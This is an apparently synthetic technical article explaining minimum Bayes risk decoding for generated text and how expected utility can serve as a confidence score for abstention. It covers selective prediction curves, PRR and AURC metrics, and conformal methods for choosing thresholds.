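# Expected Bayes risk as a confidence score for deciding when a generative model should abstain

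## Generated text, expected utility and the option to decline

Expected Bayes risk is an estimate of how wrong a generated text is likely to be. The generator produces several candidate texts for one input, a program compares each with the others, and a candidate that resembles the rest gets a low risk. Researchers have used such scores since the 1990s to choose which candidate to show, first in parsing and speech recognition and later in machine translation. A newer use is to decline to answer, or hand the input to a person, when even the best candidate has a high risk.

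### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Take an output y made up of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Its probability, given an input x, is the product of the token probabilities:

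p(y | x) = p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | x, w₁) · p(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) · …

This product is the sequence likelihood. The last token is always a marker that ends the text, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping at each point. Every factor is smaller than one, so each extra token lowers the likelihood. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves.

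A procedure called decoding turns these probabilities into a text. The simplest kind is sampling, in which a program draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws the end marker. Two runs on the same input will usually give different texts. Engineers often reshape the probabilities before drawing, most commonly with a temperature setting, which concentrates the draws on likely tokens when it is below one.

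Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but that token may lead only to improbable continuations. To reduce this risk, beam search keeps n partial outputs instead of one. At each step it extends every partial output with every token in the vocabulary, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the n best. Outputs that already end in the end marker are not extended, but they are still ranked with the rest. The search stops when the best-scoring output is complete, and the system can return that output alone or the whole list. The list never contains the same string twice, whereas sampling may well return a likely string several times.

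### Why the most probable string can be a poor answer

Greedy decoding and beam search look like fast approximations to an ideal search for the single most probable string, which statisticians call the mode. Checking every string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to avoid checking them all in machine translation. Adding tokens can only lower an output's log-probability, so once a program has one complete output, it can discard every partial output that already scores worse. Beam search supplies that first complete output, and an exhaustive search through what remains is slow but certain to find the mode.

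They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences and scored 29.3. Beam search with ten partial outputs missed it for 57.7% and scored 30.3. Exact search always found it and scored 2.1. The most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker, for 51.8% of all sentences and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens.

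This happens partly because a shorter output's probability is the product of fewer factors. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned outputs shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the translations that exact search found were only slightly longer than the minimum.

Paraphrase can make a wrong output the most probable one, even when the model puts most of its probability on correct outputs. Suppose that a model puts 90% of its probability on correct translations of a sentence, spread evenly over 300 phrasings. Each phrasing then has 0.3%. If the empty string has 0.5% and no other output has more, it is the mode, and a perfect search for the most probable output will return it.

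Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely real translation models spread their probability by drawing 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Between English and German, the distinct strings among those samples covered on average only 7 to 9% of the total probability. Between English and Nepali or Sinhala, which had little training data, they covered less than 1%. For 46.7% of the sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different. The empty string appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and in those cases it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. A string can therefore be the mode even if the model almost never produces it.

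The two teams disagreed about what had gone wrong. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models, which they thought failed to account for whether a translation preserves the source's content. Eikema and Aziz put much of the blame on searching for the mode. Their samples resembled human translations fairly well in length, word choice and word order, and did so more closely than beam search outputs. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a later thesis, agrees that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but also asks what causes bad modes and whether methods that seek high probability can be useful despite them.

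The dispute matters for abstention because a score that averages over a model's distribution can be no better than that distribution. The 51.8% figure is dated. It comes from one translation model of its time, and the figure for a stronger model in the same study was 25.8%. But even a stronger model would split probability among paraphrases, because there are many ways to say the same thing.

### Expected utility and the minimum Bayes risk rule

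Sequence likelihood gives a phrasing no credit for the probability of nearly identical phrasings. Giving that credit requires a utility function u(y, y'), which scores how good the output y' would be if y were the right answer. The utility is usually a measure of text similarity, such as BLEU or BERTScore. BERTScore compares two texts using the numerical representations that a neural network computes for their words.

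Nobody knows the right answer when the system is running, so the calculation uses the model's own probabilities in its place. The expected utility of an output is its average utility over all the answers the model considers possible, each weighted by its probability:

U(y') = Σ p(y | x) · u(y, y'), with the sum running over all strings y

The Bayes risk of y' is the same average with a loss in place of the utility. The loss is either −u or, for a utility between 0 and 1, 1 − u. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the string with the lowest Bayes risk and therefore the highest expected utility.

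Searching for the mode is a special case. If the utility is 1 when the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, only one term of the sum remains, U(y') equals p(y' | x), and the rule returns the most probable string. Kumar and Byrne (2002), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Word Alignments of Bilingual Texts*, observed that choosing the most probable output is optimal only for an "overly harsh" loss, one that penalises a near miss as heavily as nonsense. With a softer utility, the 300 phrasings in the example above raise one another's expected utility. Eikema and Aziz point out that if all 1,000 samples are different, frequency cannot separate an empty string from the other 999, but the empty string's expected utility is very low because it resembles none of them.

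As written, the rule is impossible to carry out. It requires a sum over all strings and then a search over all strings for the best one. The usual remedy cuts both down to the same finite collection. The system generates N outputs y₁, …, y_N, the hypothesis set, and each of them plays two parts, as a candidate and as a stand-in for the right answer. The estimated expected utility of a candidate y' is

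Û(y') = (1/N) · [u(y₁, y') + u(y₂, y') + … + u(y_N, y')]

and the system returns the candidate with the highest value. If the outputs come from sampling, repeated strings stay in the collection, so that a string which the model produces often also counts often. Thirty outputs require about 900 comparisons, which is why the method is slow when the utility function is itself a neural network.

Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, explain that this formula relies on two approximations. The ideal quantity is the average utility over the answers that people would give. Because that distribution is unknown, the model's distribution replaces it, and a finite sample then replaces the model's distribution. More samples can reduce the sampling error, but not the error from any difference between the model's distribution and the human one.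 Jinnai and Ariu also observe that the method picks the most central output, called a medoid, which is the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the other members.

Central outputs are often good, though early results for neural translation were mixed. Eikema and Aziz compared beam search with MBR decoding over 30 samples. Their utility was METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. MBR decoding averaged 26.0 against 24.3 for beam search on language pairs with little training data. Between English and German, beam search did better, with 37.1 against 34.4, though they suggested that more samples might close the gap. A single random English-German sample scored far lower, at 23.6. When they used the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples, the score was 38.3, so the samples included better translations than the ones MBR decoding chose.

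The rule comes from Bayesian decision theory and is much older than neural translation. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, trace its use on language to work on parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s. In 2002 Kumar and Byrne borrowed it from speech recognition and applied it first to word alignment, which matches the words of a French sentence to those of its English counterpart. They built decoders for four loss functions and tested them on 207 sentence pairs from the Canadian parliamentary record. Under every error measure, the decoder built for the matching loss did best. Two years later, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, they applied the rule to translation from Chinese into English. Statistical translation systems of that period also used imperfect models, which is why, according to the survey page *Minimum Bayes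 Risk*, researchers did not simply take the most likely output. The method was first used to re-rank a list of the best translations. Later versions worked on lattices, compact graphs that hold many more alternatives.

MBR decoding returned for neural models once the defects of the mode and of beam search had become clear. By then the same calculation was also spreading under other names. Bertsch and colleagues show that self-consistency, a popular technique in which a language model works through a problem several times and the most frequent final answer is selected, is MBR decoding with exact match on the final answer as the utility. An answer's expected utility is then the fraction of attempts that produce it.

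Bertsch and colleagues tested MBR decoding on news summaries, using ROUGE-1, a count of shared words, as the utility. The ROUGE-1 score rose from 43.98 with greedy decoding to 46.89 with MBR. BERTScore, which the system had not optimised, rose from 88.04 to 88.41. The choice of utility therefore partly determines what the method appears to improve, and the same caution applies when the utility is used to measure confidence.

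### When declining is the better choice

The system described so far always answers. The theory of when a system should decline predates its use with generated text. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out an optimal rule for when a classifier should decline. Chow (1970) then derived the general relation between how often a classifier errs and how often it declines, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

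*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) states Chow's rule by assigning a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed c to declining. If p is the probability of the most probable class, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c, that is, when p is at least 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

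For generated text the same reasoning needs one change, since a translation is rarely just right or wrong. Expected utility takes the place of p. Write u₀ for the utility of declining, which might be the value of sending the input to a human translator, less the delay and the fee. The system should give its best candidate ŷ only if

U(ŷ) > u₀

If the utility is exact match, U(ŷ) is the probability of the most probable string and u₀ is 1 − c, which gives Chow's rule (at equality, answering and abstaining have the same expected utility). In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) propose abstaining when expected utility is low and trusting the output more when it is high. Answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold is called selective prediction.

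Setting u₀ is difficult because it has to be in the same units as the utility, and few people can say what a human translator is worth in BERTScore points. In practice, people set the threshold from data by looking at how quality changes as the system declines more often. Errors in the probabilities are a more serious problem. Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals once the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a language model's certainly do.

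Choosing an output is also easier than deciding whether to trust it. A program choosing an output only has to rank the candidates for one input, so a shift that raises or lowers all their scores by the same amount makes no difference. Such shifts matter a great deal when the program is deciding whether to abstain, because it then has to compare scores between inputs. If a request has many different good answers, the candidates will resemble one another only a little, and their expected utility will be low even if every candidate is fine. Expected utility will be high, however, when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample. MBR decoding can therefore pick outputs well even though its scores are a poor guide to when the system should abstain.

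## How selective prediction curves are read and a threshold is chosen

A selective prediction curve shows whether a confidence score is a good guide to abstention. It plots the quality of the remaining answers as the system drops more of the lowest-scoring outputs from a test set of judged outputs. If quality rises, the score ranks outputs from different inputs well, which abstention requires. Most thresholds are chosen from the same kind of curve, drawn on held-out data.

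### Drawing the curve

Each test output has a confidence score, which the system can compute on its own, and a quality score, which usually comes from comparing the output with a human reference. The confidence score is used only to rank the outputs from most to least confident. The curve then shows the average quality of the top-ranked outputs for every fraction kept, from a single output up to the whole test set.

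Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this way of testing to deep networks, using image classifiers with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Earlier work on neural networks had required users to set penalties for errors and abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought these penalties were often too hard to specify, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. For generated text, the loss is usually one minus the quality score.

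Suppose a test set has five outputs whose quality, from the most to the least confident, is 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. The average quality is 0.9 for the first output, 0.75 for the first two, and so on. The table compares this order with that of an oracle, which sorts the outputs by their true quality, and with a random order. Under a random order, the quality stays at 0.58 on average however many outputs the program drops.

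| Coverage | Mean quality, score's order | Mean quality, oracle's order | Mean quality, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 2/5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 3/5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 4/5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 5/5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The score misorders two pairs, placing the 0.6 before the 0.8 and the 0.2 before the 0.4. Because of the first mistake, mean quality rises slightly as coverage grows from two fifths to three fifths. Mean quality normally falls as a system answers more inputs, but it can rise in places when the order is imperfect. These increases make statistical guarantees harder to prove.

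Papers plot the same information in several ways. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage and usually rises from left to right. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining outputs against the share rejected, which is one minus the coverage. A prediction-rejection curve replaces accuracy with a graded quality score. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) uses one to test programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. At a rejection rate α, it removes the ⌊αn⌋ most uncertain of n graphs and averages a quality score over the rest.

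One can read any of these curves vertically, by fixing the coverage and comparing quality. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the classifier's highest class probability and more than 20% with a score based on repeated noisy runs of the network. Reading horizontally means fixing the tolerable error and comparing coverage. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will fail, reports the share of questions a system can answer at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. A horizontal reading is often closer to what a buyer wants to know. If one system must reject 80% of its inputs to keep errors within 20%, and another must reject 60%, the second answers twice as many.

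### One number for the whole curve

To compare many scores, researchers summarize each curve by the area under it. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks at equally spaced coverages, about 0.28 in the example. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk when the target coverage is picked at random. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the same average for accuracy, or for quality when outputs are graded, and is 0.72 in the example. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that AURC is one minus AUARC, so the two carry the same information.

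An area mixes the quality of the outputs with the quality of the ranking. Even the oracle reaches only 0.75 in the example, because some of the outputs are poor. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by comparing the score with both a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (area of score − area of random) / (area of oracle − area of random)

Averaging the columns of the table gives 0.724 for the score, 0.754 for the oracle and 0.580 for random rejection. The PRR is therefore 0.144 / 0.174, or about 0.83, so the score's order achieves 83% of the improvement that a perfect order would. A PRR of 0 means that the score's order is no better than chance. A negative PRR means that rejecting the least confident outputs makes the remainder worse. The PRR can also fall below −1. In this example, the reverse of the oracle's order would have a PRR of −1.06.

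The exact PRR depends on how the program computes the area. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on the uncertainty of groups of AI agents, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and stops at the last remaining output. Applying this rule to all three curves in the example gives a PRR of 0.79 instead of 0.83. With thousands of outputs, the difference is negligible.

A bigger discrepancy comes from an older definition with the same name. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), an oracle replaces each rejected output with a correct one, and the curve tracks the error of the whole test set. Random rejection then gives a straight line that slopes down from the base error rate, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) explains, instead of a flat one. The five outputs have a PRR of 0.78 under this definition. More recent papers such as *ReDAct* (2026), which studies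 when an AI agent should defer to another model, credit the 2020 paper for PRR but average the quality of only the remaining outputs. Readers comparing PRR values across papers have to check which definition each one used.

The two definitions weight confident mistakes differently. With averages over the remaining outputs, the most confident output enters every average and is the only output in the first. Its loss counts about 11 times as much as that of the least confident output in the example, and would count about 7,500 times as much in a test set of 1,000 outputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is excessive and that AUARC has the same flaw. PRR also has it when it uses averages over the remaining outputs, because for a fixed set of outputs it is AURC on a different scale.

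Traub and colleagues recommend dividing the total loss on answered inputs by the number of all inputs, which they call the generalised risk. The area under its curve is the average risk of an undetected failure. A mistake's weight then falls in equal steps from the most confident answer to the least confident. The older PRR uses the same curve, up to scale. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them.

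AURC is not a neutral summary, but that doesn't make generalised risk always better. A translation service that publishes only the most confident tenth of its translations has good reason to care mainly about confident mistakes. The best number for it is the selective risk at 10% coverage, so it doesn't need an area under the curve.

### What can mislead a reader

The most common error is to assume that a higher curve means a better confidence score. Every curve starts at the system's quality at full coverage, so a system with better outputs starts higher. Suppose a second system produces five outputs, each with a quality of 0.80. Its curve is flat at 0.80 and lies above the example's curve everywhere except at the lowest coverage, even though its outputs are equally good and no score could rank them by quality. A fair comparison of two scores applies both to the same outputs.

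This is hard for MBR decoding because changing the utility function can change both which candidate the system returns and how confident it is. PRR helps, but it cannot fully separate the two effects, because the oracle's advantage over random rejection itself depends on how good and how varied the outputs are. A related correction subtracts the oracle's AURC from the score's, but according to Traub and colleagues, several studies have found that the result still depends on the classifier's overall accuracy.

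The low-coverage end of a curve is unreliable because it is estimated from few examples. If a system errs on 10% of inputs, its measured error rate has a standard error of about one percentage point on 1,000 outputs, but more than nine points on any 10 of them. AURC takes a plain average over the curve, so it weights both estimates equally.

Partly for this kind of reason, many papers compute PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%. *ReDAct* and *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidence scores for language models, both do this, and say that excessive rejection would otherwise inflate the quality figures artificially. The cut-off is sensible for systems that have to answer most requests, but it ignores mistakes near the top of the ranking. If the same five outputs are in the order 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, their PRR over the whole curve is only 0.48. If the program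 can reject at most half of them, it never rejects any of the first three, so their order has no effect and the PRR is 1.

In translation studies, the BLEU score for a whole test set is not the mean of its sentence scores, because BLEU adds up the matches from all sentences before computing a score. Suppose 9 of the 10 words in a short translation match the reference, and 10 of the 40 words in a long one. The average of the two word precisions is 57.5%, but the pooled precision is 19 out of 50, or 38%. Researchers therefore have to recompute BLEU for every subset. Even an oracle that sorts by sentence-level BLEU may not produce the best possible curve, and the curve for a random order may not be perfectly flat.

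Some studies turn graded quality into right or wrong before drawing a curve. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for image captions with a cut-off on the similarity to a reference caption. The choice of cut-off can change the PRR. In the example, the order is perfect and the PRR is 1 if outputs with a quality of at least 0.5 count as right, but the PRR drops to 0.68 if the cut-off is 0.7. Exact match with a reference is stricter still. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that exact match made their system reject far too many answers, since a question can have several valid ones. They instead judged whether the reference answer follows logically from the generated answer.

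The judge can also share a bias with the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by a confidence score and a quality metric systematically favours that score, with length as the main example. If longer outputs get both lower confidence and lower marks from the metric, confidence will appear to predict errors even where it is unrelated to correctness. More test data will not average this out, because the shared bias shifts the result in one direction.

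Expected utility is especially prone to this problem because its utility function is often a metric that could also serve as the judge. If BERTScore is used for both, any quirk of BERTScore raises the expected and the obtained utility together. Vashurin and colleagues mostly avoided this by using one model to compare outputs and other metrics to judge them. They judged summaries with AlignScore, which checks a summary against its source document. When they also tried AlignScore as the similarity function, their results on summaries improved. They suggest that AlignScore handles longer texts better because it compares them in chunks, but a shared bias would produce the same improvement, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

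A good curve also doesn't show whether the scores' values are accurate. Halving every confidence score leaves the curve and the PRR unchanged because the order stays the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv saw this as an advantage, because a network's class probabilities can be useful for ranking even if nobody trusts them as probabilities.

A confidence estimator can be well calibrated and still rank answers badly, or the reverse. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is right half the time. An estimator that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to trust. Another estimator, which gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, has a calibration error of 0.25 but separates right from wrong perfectly. For graded outputs, the comparable measure is the generalised calibration error, which compares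 expected with obtained utility. Rabanser divides the gap between a real curve and the oracle's into five sources of error and concludes that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking. Recalibration that rescales the scores without reordering them does not change the curve.

### Choosing an operating point

A deployed system needs one threshold. If its owner can state what errors and abstentions cost, Chow's rule supplies it.

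Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, build the same idea into a scoring rule. For a required confidence τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing. Answering therefore pays only when the probability of being right exceeds τ. Over a whole test set, the average score is

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − threshold)

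where the threshold is τ and the risk is the error rate among the answers given. At a threshold of 0.85, a system that answers 40% of questions with 10% errors has a utility of 0.02. One that answers 60% with 16% errors has a utility of −0.006, so its owner would do better to switch it off.

Terven and colleagues warn that the identity holds at a single fixed threshold, not for figures pooled across thresholds. Suppose a system has 60% coverage and 20% risk at a threshold of 0.65, and 10% coverage and 5% risk at a threshold of 0.85. The two utilities are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Pooling the answers first and using the mean threshold of 0.75 gives 35% coverage, a risk of about 17.9% and a utility of only 0.025.

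The identity also holds for graded quality if u₀, the utility of declining, replaces the threshold. The gain from having the system is then coverage × (mean quality − u₀). If u₀ is 0.5 in the five-output example, the gain is 0.08 with one answer, 0.10 with two, 0.16 with three, 0.10 with four and 0.08 with five. The system should answer three of the five inputs, so the threshold should be just below the third output's score. This calculation uses obtained quality, so unlike comparing an expected utility directly with u₀, it works even when the scores are badly calibrated.

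Many owners find it easier to set a target risk. They can move down the ranked list of held-out outputs and take the lowest threshold at which the selective risk still meets the target. With a target of 0.25, the example again allows three answers. But a threshold picked this way from many candidates may meet the target on a small sample partly by luck, and may well miss it on new inputs. Even zero errors in 50 answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 5.8%.

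Geifman and El-Yaniv designed an algorithm for choosing a threshold that accounts for the possibility that a sample contains unusually few errors by chance. It sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. For each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the binomial distribution to compute the highest true error rate compatible with that count. It divides the permitted chance of failure among all the thresholds it tries, because each one is another chance to get a misleadingly low error count. It returns a threshold and a bound on the selective risk that holds with a probability chosen in advance.

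They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right about 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. They set the permitted chance of failure at 0.1%.

| Target error | Guaranteed bound | Error on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
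| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Reducing the error rate from about 6.5% to under 1% thus meant losing a little over a fifth of the coverage. Lee and colleagues adapted the method to language models, using their logical test of correctness instead of matching labels.

### Guarantees from conformal risk control

The binomial bound requires answers to be simply right or wrong. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, works with any bounded loss and therefore suits graded text. It needs n labelled calibration examples, a highest possible loss B and a target α. It also requires that raising the threshold λ never increases the loss on any example. The rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

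(total loss on the calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B treats the next input as if it had the greatest possible loss. If the average is still acceptable with B included, the expected loss on the next input is at most α. With 1,000 examples, a loss of 0 or 1 and a target of 5%, this correction reduces the number of errors allowed only from 50 to 49. With 18 or fewer examples at the same target, no threshold can satisfy the rule, so the system has to abstain on every input.

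The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new input could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this, but calibrating on last year's news articles and deploying on this year's chat messages would violate it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that the guarantee is an average over both the new input and the choice of calibration examples, so the true risk for a particular calibration set may exceed the target. With a target of 5%, the theorem alone can only rule out, at 90% confidence, a true risk of 50% or more, which is almost no reassurance about a single deployment. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stronger in this respect because it limits the probability that the chosen threshold has a true risk above the target.

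Selective risk does not meet the requirement that loss never rises with the threshold. In the five-output example, raising the threshold to drop the third output increases the selective risk from 0.23 to 0.25. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise in this way, its expected value may come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

One solution is to control a loss that is 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases this loss. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, with a confidence score closely related to expected utility. The system samples several responses, counts how many of the others are similar enough to match each one, returns the response with the most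 matches, and abstains if its count is too low. This is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In question-answering tests with a Gemini Pro model, the method kept the rate of wrong answers within the chosen limit.

That limit applies to the share of all questions answered wrongly, not the share of answers that are wrong. Traub and colleagues distinguish these as generalised risk and selective risk. A 5% limit allows one answer in ten to be wrong if the system answers half the questions, and one in four if it answers a fifth. A system with a 10% error rate could meet the limit by tossing a coin to decide whether to answer each question. It would then answer 5% of all questions wrongly, but its answers would be no more reliable.

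Users who see only the answers will care more about the selective risk. If a loss sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter, one can prevent this by replacing its value at each threshold with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. Replacing the loss for each example separately keeps the finite-sample guarantee but leads to a stricter threshold. The threshold is less strict if only the average loss is replaced, but the guarantee then holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

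Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles selective risk directly. His algorithm takes the lowest threshold that meets the target α on the calibration data, and the guaranteed error rate among answers is α plus a correction:

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking when any single example is left out. With 999 examples, a target of 10% and an average K of 5, the correction is 0.9 percentage points. K is small when the running error rate, counted from the top of the ranking, crosses the target quickly and stays away from it. A score that ranks well tends to produce this pattern. If the error rate stays just above the target, a single example can move the cut-off many places.

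### Groups of inputs and poor scores

A guarantee that holds for the average input can still allow poor results on a particular kind of input. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions from different subjects and levels of difficulty. When the mix of groups changed between calibration and use, a single global threshold exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials. They call their method conformal risk control, but it uses binomial bounds that hold with high probability, which makes it closer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's method than to the original conformal risk control of 2022.

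To address this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each group, with broader groups as a fallback, and divide the permitted chance of failure among all the groups. On a set of school science questions, two of their three models stayed within budget in all 500 trials. Coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the global threshold. On a harder set of questions, one of these models abstained on every question. Each group also needs enough labelled examples, and Salem and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30.

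Setting a separate threshold for each kind of request could be especially useful for expected utility, which is low when a request has many different good answers. Separate thresholds account for this without changing the score.

A poor confidence score mostly reduces coverage rather than validity. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score in their proof. If the score ranks badly, their algorithm must set a stricter threshold to reach the same bound, and if it carries no information, there may be no threshold that works. Lee and colleagues use the term "selection efficiency" for the corresponding advantage of a good score, which is less abstention at the same risk. Salem and colleagues saw the loss of coverage with Gemma-3-4B, a small model whose scores predicted its errors poorly, so their method abstained more often.

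No score's guarantee is sure to hold if the inputs change. Terven and colleagues trained a component to select which of a language model's answers to release and calibrated it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. On new TriviaQA questions, it had an average coverage of 30.9% and a pooled error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for the model's own calibrated confidence. When they applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, its average utility was below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better.

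## The case for expected utility as the confidence score

The threshold methods above work with any confidence score, so they do not determine which score to use. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, argue for using decision theory to choose it. If a system picks the output with the highest expected utility, the matching measure of uncertainty is the expected loss of that output.

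### From choosing an output to trusting it

The argument assumes that the utility function is cheap to compute, that the model's distribution is, without further evidence, the best available guide to the right answer, and that the system uses MBR decoding. The uncertainty for an input x is then the minimum Bayes risk:

R(x) = min over candidates y' of Σ p(y | x) · loss(y', y)

The strongest reason to use expected utility as the confidence score is that abstaining is another option the system can choose. Suppose a system returns ŷ because its expected utility is 0.70 and the runner-up's is 0.60. If abstaining has a utility of 0.65, the system should answer, for the same reason it chose ŷ over the runner-up. If it used another score to decide whether to abstain, such as the likelihood of ŷ, it would sometimes abstain even when it estimated that answering had higher expected utility.

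The same holds when a system can answer only a fixed number of inputs. If it may answer 100 of 1,000, choosing the 100 with the highest expected utility under the model's probabilities gives the largest total expected utility, because swapping any of them for another input cannot raise the sum.

This argument does not require the language model to carry out Bayesian inference. Wang and Holmes assume only that nobody has a better distribution to use, and they point out that a non-Bayesian model may describe a user's beliefs better than any available Bayesian one.

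The argument also removes many arbitrary choices. Researchers have summarised tables of similarities between samples in many ways. Vashurin and colleagues mention counts of distinct meanings and sums of eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. For Wang and Holmes, the right summary depends only on how the system answers. The score is the sample's expected utility if the system returns one random sample, and the highest expected utility in the set if it searches for the best candidate.

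### What different losses yield

Several familiar measures of uncertainty are minimum Bayes risks for particular losses. If the output is a number and the loss is squared error, the best answer is the mean of the model's distribution and the minimum risk is the variance. For example, if a model gives equal probability to 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the best answer is 20 and the risk is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67.

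Entropy is the Bayes risk when the system outputs a probability distribution q instead of a single answer and the loss is −log q(y), which is large when q gives the right answer y a low probability. The average loss under the model's own distribution p is lowest when q equals p, and that minimum is the entropy of p.

Zero-one loss corresponds to the exact-match utility described earlier, so the risk of an output y' is 1 − p(y' | x). Vashurin and colleagues use this to bring sequence likelihood into the same framework. Scoring outputs by likelihood is therefore equivalent to scoring them by Bayes risk for a user who gains nothing from a paraphrase of the right answer.

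Even for simple questions, the choice of loss can affect whether one counts as more uncertain than another. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible answers to one question, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three possible answers to another. The zero-one risk is 0.4 for both. The entropy is 0.67 for the first question and 0.95 for the second, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The zero-one risk is the better guide for someone who sees only the top answer, since their chance of being misled is the same for both questions.

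### Where semantic agreement fits in

Many researchers had already moved from comparing strings to comparing meanings. The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. A second model judges which of several sampled answers entail each other, and the score is the entropy over the resulting groups of equivalent answers.

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, and it equals the Bayes risk under log loss on those groups. Under zero-one loss, the risk is one minus the share of answers in the largest group. Other researchers skip the grouping and average the similarities between answers. Wang and Holmes show that one such score, the degree statistic of Lin, Trivedi and Sun, is closely related to the expected utility of a randomly drawn answer. They take the similarity measure to be the user's actual utility, whereas earlier work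 treated it as a tool for detecting uncertainty.

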